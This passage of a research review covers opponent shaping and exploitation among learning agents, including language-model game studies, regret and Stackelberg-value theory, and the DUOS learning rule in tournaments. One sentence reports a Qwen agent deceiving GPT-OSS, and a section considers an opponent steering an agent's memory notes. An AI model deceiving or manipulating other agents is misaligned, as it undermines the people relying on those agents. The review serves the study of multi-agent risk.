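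*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) came nearer to testing for shaping. In its inspection game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employer was an algorithm that anticipated how the employee would adapt, so the employee had to consider how each choice would affect the employer's next one. GPT-5 did about as well as people. GPT-4.1 earned 18.5 on average, but 27.8 when prompted to predict the employer's choice before making its own.

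This skill may depend on how much the model knows about its opponent. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, had GPT-5.4 play hide-and-seek, a version of matching pennies, against algorithms with known beliefs. When they told the model what its opponent believed, it made the best available choice 96.3% of the time, up from 66.7%. Asking it to state the opponent's beliefs for itself did not reliably improve its predictions. A shaper that has to infer how its opponent learns would face the same difficulty.

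None of these three studies shows one language model shaping another, because the opponents were algorithms or fixed strategies. Hide-and-seek is also a game of pure conflict, where good prediction can look just like shaping.

### Memory

Shaping an agent through its memory remains untested. In *OpenSocialJax* (2026), language model agents play five trials of a social dilemma and carry summaries and their own notes from each trial to the next. An opponent could in principle get such an agent to write down a useful lesson, such as "this player always retaliates", but no agent in the study tries to do this.

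It is hard to guess how well an opponent could shape an agent by influencing its notes. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026) found that agents accumulated memories and reflections without reliably changing how they played, so the opponent might gain little. *The Memory Curse* (2026), however, reports that longer recall makes language model agents less inclined to cooperate, and notes a lack of large systematic studies of memory in social dilemmas.

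### Rival shapers and deployed agents

Searches of arXiv found no study that tests a language model shaper against a rival shaper. The nearest experiment is the self-play of Piche and colleagues, in which an Advantage Alignment agent trains against current and earlier versions of itself. ShapeLLM was tested only against naive learners. There also seems to be no published evidence of shaping between deployed agents. There is evidence that a language model can benefit from shaping a naive learner, but almost none about how a second designer would respond.

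The Cooperative AI Foundation's report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) came out in February 2025, before either training study. It presents opponent shaping mainly as a possible remedy for conflict, because it lets agents lead each other towards cooperation. According to the report, nobody had yet meaningfully transferred opponent shaping to language model agents or real-world settings.

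Hammond and colleagues also warn about exploitation elsewhere in their report, and these warnings don't depend on shaping. They describe agents that repeatedly exploit each other's weaknesses, which forces each to fix its own and gain new abilities. This process has produced superhuman game-playing systems, and they worry that among deployed agents it could continue without limit and in directions nobody understands. That would be an arms race in a broader sense than the one between orders of LOLA. They also warn that if an agent is committed to a fixed cooperative course, others that can adapt to it can exploit it. GPT-OSS was vulnerable in this way when the Qwen agent trained against it.

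Hammond and colleagues recommend testing agents against a wide range of others, including hostile ones, because many results on multi-agent learning assume that all agents learn in much the same way. They suggest that regulators might need to limit the size and frequency of learning updates for the most important systems. Such a limit would also restrict shaping through later training, but it would not have stopped the Qwen agent from deceiving GPT-OSS, whose weights never changed.

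## How far can a learner be exploited? Theory and exploiter training, 2019 to 2026

Experiments can show that a particular shaper exploits a particular learner, but a better exploiter might take more. Theorists have worked out how much more for players who repeat a one-shot game. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) asked how much a player can earn against an opponent that uses a "no-regret" algorithm, a common type of learning algorithm with a guarantee about its long-run payoff.

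### Regret and the Stackelberg value

Suppose an exploiter and a learner play a one-shot game T times. In round t the exploiter plays a_t, the learner plays b_t, and the learner gets u(a_t, b_t). The learner's regret per round is

(1/T) · [max_b Σ_t u(a_t, b) − Σ_t u(a_t, b_t)].

This compares the learner's payoff with what the best single action would have earned against the same moves by the exploiter. An algorithm is no-regret if this quantity shrinks to zero or below as T grows, whatever the exploiter does. A standard example is exponential weights, in which an action's probability grows exponentially with the total payoff it would have earned so far.

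Swap regret is stricter, because it allows a different replacement for each action. The learner might have done better by playing Right whenever it played Left, while leaving its other choices alone. If π assigns a replacement to each action, swap regret per round is

(1/T) · max_π Σ_t [u(a_t, π(b_t)) − u(a_t, b_t)].

The exploiter's benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most it could earn by publicly committing to one mix of actions and letting the learner choose its best reply. In Chicken, a player that commits to going straight makes the other swerve, so the value is 1 with the payoffs Lu and colleagues use. In matching pennies, the value is 0.

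Deng and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, an exploiter can get arbitrarily close to this value against any no-regret learner. It only has to keep playing almost the same mix of actions until the learner finds its best reply. To get more, it has to change its play over time.

A no-regret learner can't end up below the payoff it could have guaranteed itself, because the best single action in hindsight does at least as well as any fixed strategy. Other learners can fall below it. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, shows that for any learner that never randomises, some opponent can leave it with large regret. In matching pennies, an opponent that can predict the learner wins every round. The naive learners in the shaping experiments have no guarantee either, since they take a limited number of gradient steps on the parameters of a memory-one policy.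 In the tournament run by Lee and colleagues, the naive learner lost 0.47 per round to M-FOS in matching pennies, where choosing heads or tails at random with equal probability would have lost nothing on average.

### Beating the Stackelberg value

Exponential weights and many other no-regret algorithms are "mean-based", meaning they rarely play an action whose total past payoff is clearly below the best. These totals change slowly, and an exploiter can exploit the delay. The game below comes from Deng and colleagues, with 0.1 in place of a small constant. The exploiter chooses the row, and its payoff is listed first.

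| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. If the exploiter commits to Down more than half the time, the learner replies with Middle and the exploiter gets −2. If the exploiter commits to Up at least half the time, no column gives it more than 0 on average.

Suppose the exploiter now plays Up for 500 rounds and then Down for 500, against a learner that always picks the action that would have earned it the most so far. The next table shows each action's total by a given round.

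| After round | Left | Middle | Right | Learner's next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | – |

The learner plays Left for the first 550 rounds and Right for the last 450. The exploiter earns 2 in each of those last 450 rounds, an average of 0.9 per round over the whole game. The learner's total is 0, and no single action would have earned more, so it has no regret. But its swap regret is 0.45 per round, because Middle would have earned 1 in every round when the learner played Right. The learner doesn't switch to Middle because Middle's total still includes the losses from the first 500 rounds.

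Hartline explains why a no-swap-regret learner would escape. The learner keeps a separate record for the rounds in which it played each action, so when it switches to Right, it starts collecting fresh data. Middle soon looks better, and the exploiter then gets −2 per round.

### Why low swap regret caps the gain

Against a learner with no swap regret, an exploiter can earn at most the Stackelberg value per round on average. The proof considers each of the learner's actions separately. In the rounds where the learner played Left, the exploiter used some mix of moves, and Left was a best reply to that mix because the learner has no swap regret. The exploiter therefore earned no more in those rounds than it could have by committing to the mix, and no commitment earns more than the Stackelberg value. The same argument applies to every other action, so the bound holds for the whole game.

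Deng and colleagues also prove the same cap for every no-regret learner in constant-sum games, such as matching pennies, and in games where the learner has only two actions. With two actions, low regret implies low swap regret, because the only possible swaps are to replace the first action with the second, the second with the first, or both, and the gain from doing both is the sum of the other two gains.

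A learner with more actions needs the stronger property, low swap regret. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that if a learner's swap regret stays high, then in some game an exploiter can beat the Stackelberg value by at least half that regret.

The cap can take a long time to take effect. Hartline gives a game with a Stackelberg value of 0 in which the learner loses a small amount ε by choosing the action the exploiter prefers. With ε = 0.01, a learner whose regret has fallen to 0.01 per round could still be giving the exploiter 1 per round.

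An algorithm that protects one learner also doesn't necessarily protect several. In an example from *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026), two learners each want to match the exploiter's action, while the exploiter wants them to disagree with each other. Both learners use the same no-swap-regret algorithm and see the same payoffs, so they mix their actions in the same proportions, but each draws its action independently. If the exploiter can keep the mix near even, they disagree in about half of the rounds. The paper proves that an exploiter can manipulate such learners jointly, although neither has swap regret.

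### Is the safest learner the best choice?

Limiting an exploiter's gain doesn't necessarily raise the learner's own payoff, which is what a designer cares about. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) compares learning algorithms when the designer doesn't know the opponent's payoffs. One algorithm dominates another if it does at least as well against every possible opponent and clearly better against some.

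The main tool is an algorithm's "menu", the set of long-run average outcomes that an opponent can bring about by choosing its moves. The opponent picks the outcome it likes best from the menu. All no-swap-regret algorithms have the same menu, so a strategic opponent does equally well against any of them. No other algorithm dominates them, but in many games some algorithm dominates exponential weights.

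Still, low swap regret isn't always the best choice. Infinitely many other algorithms are also undominated, and Arunachaleswaran and colleagues point to contract problems in which both sides gain when the learner uses a manipulable algorithm. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) also finds that requiring low swap regret can lower a learner's own reward. In some games, a learner facing a no-swap-regret opponent is never worse off, and sometimes better off, using an algorithm that guarantees only no-regret.

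### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

All of these theorems measure regret over the actions of a one-shot game. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always earns 1 more per round, so a no-regret learner must defect in all but a vanishing share of rounds. The exploiter can't get more than the Stackelberg value of −2, the payoff for mutual defection, but the learner usually does no better.

Minimizing ordinary regret is a bad goal here because regret is calculated as if the opponent's moves didn't depend on the learner's. A player that always cooperates with tit-for-tat averages −1 per round. Its regret is 1 per round, because defecting against the same cooperative moves would have earned 0. A learner that eliminates this regret ends up defecting and averages −2.

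*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) defines policy regret by comparing the learner with the best fixed policy, given how the opponent would have responded to *that* policy. Against tit-for-tat, constant cooperation has no policy regret and constant defection has a policy regret of 1. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) proves that, against some opponents with memory, every learner with low policy regret has high external regret, and vice versa.

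No learner can keep policy regret low against every opponent. For example, one opponent might cooperate forever only if the learner starts by cooperating, and another only if the learner starts by defecting, so either first move rules out lasting cooperation with one of them. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022) studies this kind of problem with a closely related measure, adaptive regret, and reaches a negative conclusion.

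Cooperation can still be on a learner's menu if the learner accepts some regret. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that a learner can enlarge its menu by following an agreed schedule of moves and returning to its original algorithm if the opponent departs from the schedule. In the prisoner's dilemma, the schedule could be permanent cooperation and the original algorithm permanent defection. The opponent would then choose mutual cooperation, which gives it −1, over mutual defection, which gives it −2. Brafman and Tennenholtz's agents work similarly.

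We can also apply the theorems to memory-one policies by treating a whole policy as one action and a whole episode as one round. Suppose each player picks a policy from a finite list before every episode, and the learner's list includes constant defection. A no-regret learner would then average at least −2, so M-FOS could not push it down to −2.14, the score to which it pushed a naive learner. But an extortioner commits to a policy and lets its opponent find the best reply, so the Stackelberg value of this larger game can be close to −0.5, and low swap regret would not prevent extortion.

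The guarantee would also be slow to take effect. If a learner uses exponential weights to choose among the 32 memory-one policies that never randomise, the bound Hartline gives still allows a regret of about 1.1 per round after 100 episodes, which is more than the payoff difference between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) develops a more suitable measure, profile swap regret, for a wider class called polytope games, and gives efficient algorithms that keep it low. In those games, keeping it low is equivalent to being non-manipulable, but the exploiter can still get the Stackelberg value.

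### DUOS: a learning rule found by training

Since the theorems give little protection over short training runs, Lee and colleagues measured exploitation by experiment. Their method, Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping (DUOS), trains a neural network to be the learning rule. In the games with two actions it works like this:

1. The agent plays a match of 20 rounds with a memory-one policy.
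2. For each of the policy's five situations, it records how often the situation arose, how often the opponent then cooperated, its own chance of cooperating, and its own average reward.
3. The network reads these records and the agent's own payoff table, and it also remembers earlier matches. It outputs a change in the log-odds of cooperating in each situation, limited to 1 in either direction.
4. The agent changes its policy accordingly and plays the next match.

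After training, the network stays fixed, and the policy restarts from a random initialization with each new opponent. The rule has no access to the opponent's policy, parameters, rewards or learning rule. Unlike M-FOS, it can't replace the whole policy in one step.

Training rewards the network for the agent's average return over up to 100 matches. Lee and colleagues add random noise to the policy changes, run four series of matches from the same starting policies, and reinforce the changes that led to better later returns than in the other three series. The method therefore doesn't differentiate through the opponent's learning. In the first stage, 40% of opponents are copies of DUOS, 40% are naive learners, 10% are fixed policies that almost always cooperate, and 10% are fixed policies that almost always defect.

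In the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the finished rule averaged 3.96 against a naive learner over 50 matches. The naive learner averaged 0.90, less than the 1 that constant defection guarantees. In the last match, the learner cooperated 92.9% of the time and DUOS's reward was 4.39. When Lee and colleagues instead held DUOS's final policy fixed from the first match, the learner ended up cooperating only 14.1% of the time, and DUOS's reward in the last match was 1.37. As in the game with three columns, the exploiter gains by changing its play faster than the learner can adjust.

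Two copies of DUOS cooperated with each other, averaging 2.93. But in self-play, each copy was trained on the average of both copies' returns, which directly rewarded joint success. The result therefore doesn't show that copies trained only on their own returns would cooperate.

### Six rounds against exploiters

DUOS then went through a small arms race. In each of six rounds, Lee and colleagues did the following:

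1. They froze DUOS and trained a new exploiter to maximise its own return against it. The exploiter saw DUOS's current policy exactly and chose its own policy afterwards.
2. They tested the earlier versions of DUOS against all the exploiters so far, and calculated the mixture of exploiters that held those versions to the lowest returns.
3. They trained DUOS further against a new mix: 30% copies of itself, 25% naive learners, 30% exploiters from that mixture, and 15% fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat.

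To measure the effect, they trained fresh exploiters against DUOS as it was before and after the six rounds. An exploiter's gain is its return minus the return of a simple reference strategy against the same rule. The reference strategy was an even mix of heads and tails in matching pennies and tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma.

| Game | Gain before | Gain after | 95% interval for the change | Runs in which the gain fell |
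|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 0.376 | 0.144 | −0.292 to −0.171 | 10 of 10 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.106 | 0.078 | −0.114 to +0.057 | 3 of 5 |

The training clearly improved DUOS's play in matching pennies, including against shapers it had never met in training. DUOS lost to M-FOS and SHAPER before the six rounds of training and beat both afterwards. Its average tournament score rose by 0.043 (interval +0.022 to +0.065).

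In the prisoner's dilemma, the average score rose by only 0.020, with an interval of −0.151 to +0.191, so the training may have had no effect. It had less to fix in this game because the exploiters had gained little before it. The method also fits this game less well because it selects the exploiters that most reduce DUOS's return. Outside zero-sum games, these need not be the exploiters that gain the most.

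Even in matching pennies, an exploiter could still win against DUOS after six rounds of training. Choosing heads or tails at random with equal probability would have prevented this, but that strategy wins nothing from any opponent. DUOS departed from it and so won 0.19 per round of play from a naive learner. Lee and colleagues compared only the first and last versions of the rule, so we can't tell whether more training rounds would have reduced the exploiters' gain to zero.

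### Do more elaborate methods win?

Lee and colleagues entered DUOS and other methods in a round-robin tournament for each game. The table gives the average rewards per round over 50 matches for some of the entrants, excluding play against copies of themselves. In Chicken and Stag Hunt, DUOS used the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma.

| Method | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
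|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.64 | −0.20 | 1.53 | 3.34 |
| LOLA | 1.96 | −0.08 | 1.49 | 3.55 |
| POLA | 1.79 | 0.03 | 1.34 | 3.60 |
| M-FOS | 1.91 | 0.01 | 1.34 | 3.67 |
| SHAPER | 1.94 | 0.12 | 1.35 | 3.58 |
| Reciprocator | 1.64 | – | 1.56 | 2.76 |
| DUOS | 2.18 | 0.07 | 1.52 | 3.42 |

More sophisticated methods did not consistently rank higher across the games. M-FOS came first in Stag Hunt and last in Chicken, where naive learners came second. In the prisoner's dilemma, LOLA did slightly better than M-FOS and SHAPER, although M-FOS saw its opponents' policies and LOLA had to infer them. DUOS scored highest in that game even though it earned less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings, because the score depends on how much a method earns, not on whether it beats its opponent. The tournaments had no explicit second-order version of LOLA, so they don't directly test the original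 hierarchy of orders.

In Chicken, the result depends heavily on who else is playing. M-FOS and SHAPER mostly crashed into each other and the other shapers, while the naive learner gave way to both and scored about 1 each time. Before SHAPER joined the tournament, DUOS ranked first and naive learners fourth. Adding SHAPER, another aggressive entrant, moved naive learners up to second and DUOS down to third.

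In the full results for all four games, no entrant earned more against DUOS than a second copy of DUOS did. In the prisoner's dilemma, the copy earned 2.93 and the next best, LOLA, earned 2.76. Two designers who both chose DUOS would therefore have no reason to switch to another entrant. This is partly because DUOS, unlike M-FOS and SHAPER, had trained with copies of itself. A purpose-built exploiter might still earn more than the copy. In the Coin Game, both SHAPER and M-FOS did better against DUOS than a copy did, but there DUOS's training had produced little more than an ordinary policy gradient.

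A less exploitable rule does not always earn more. Lee and colleagues also trained a version of DUOS on Chicken, which scored 2.11 in the tournament without SHAPER, compared with 1.81 for the rule from the prisoner's dilemma. Yet a trained exploiter gained 0.885 against the Chicken-trained version and only 0.020 against the other rule. The Chicken-trained version swerves when its opponent keeps going straight, so it earned 0.98 against M-FOS instead of 0.11. Swerving also raised M-FOS's average score from 1.60 to 2.31, and the Chicken-trained version ranked only third. It is therefore the better choice for a designer who wants the highest reward, but not for one who wants to finish ahead of rivals.

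### Which learning rules survive selection

In a tournament every method appears once, whereas in an evolving population successful methods become more common, which changes the mix of opponents the others face. McAvoy and colleagues found selfish learning unstable in most of the games they studied, and compared it with a rule that has two goals. A learner following this rule tries to raise the players' total payoff when their payoffs are close, and to reduce the difference when they are far apart. Both kinds of learner try small random changes to a memory-one policy and keep those that serve their current goal.

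In a prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs plus 2, selfish learning won against a rule that pursues both a high total payoff and equality if selection acted after fewer than about 20 learning steps. After about 60 steps, the second rule could drive selfish learners out even when it started out rare. A learner with this rule begins to cooperate conditionally, giving up some of its own payoff, and this gives a selfish partner a reason to cooperate too. The effect resembles shaping, but the learner doesn't need to predict how its partner will learn. The rule needs both goals, because learners that pursued only the total were exploited by selfish partners, and those that pursued only equality often settled for equally low payoffs.

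Selfish learning could survive where selfish pairs already reach an efficient outcome, as in versions of Chicken where players do best by taking turns. The study doesn't show whether a learner like M-FOS could invade a population of fair-minded learners.

*Evolution of noisy learning in games* finds an escalation, though in a simpler trait than a shaper's order. Each learner has a sensitivity, which determines how reliably it switches to an action with a higher payoff. In most prisoner's dilemmas, the more sensitive learner always had the advantage, so sensitivity rose without limit. As it rose, players defected more and the population's average payoff fell.

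The escalation stopped in many games like Chicken. Erratic learners can do better than responsive ones in those games, so selection no longer favoured increases beyond some point. In some stag hunts, the population split into two groups, one highly sensitive and the other acting almost at random.

Biologists have found similar splits in other models of competition. McNamara, Houston and Leimar (2021), in *Learning, exploitation and bias in games*, studied groups in which an action becomes less profitable as more members choose it. Because members learn from experience, an individual can exploit the others by steering them into the less rewarding role. McNamara, Dall and colleagues (2024), in *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition*, then let the learning rules evolve in models that included hawk–dove, the biologists' version of Chicken. Learners readily evolved biases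 in how they valued different actions. In many cases, the population moved towards a level of bias at which learners with either more bias or less did better than average, so selection favoured a mixture of learning rules over any single one.
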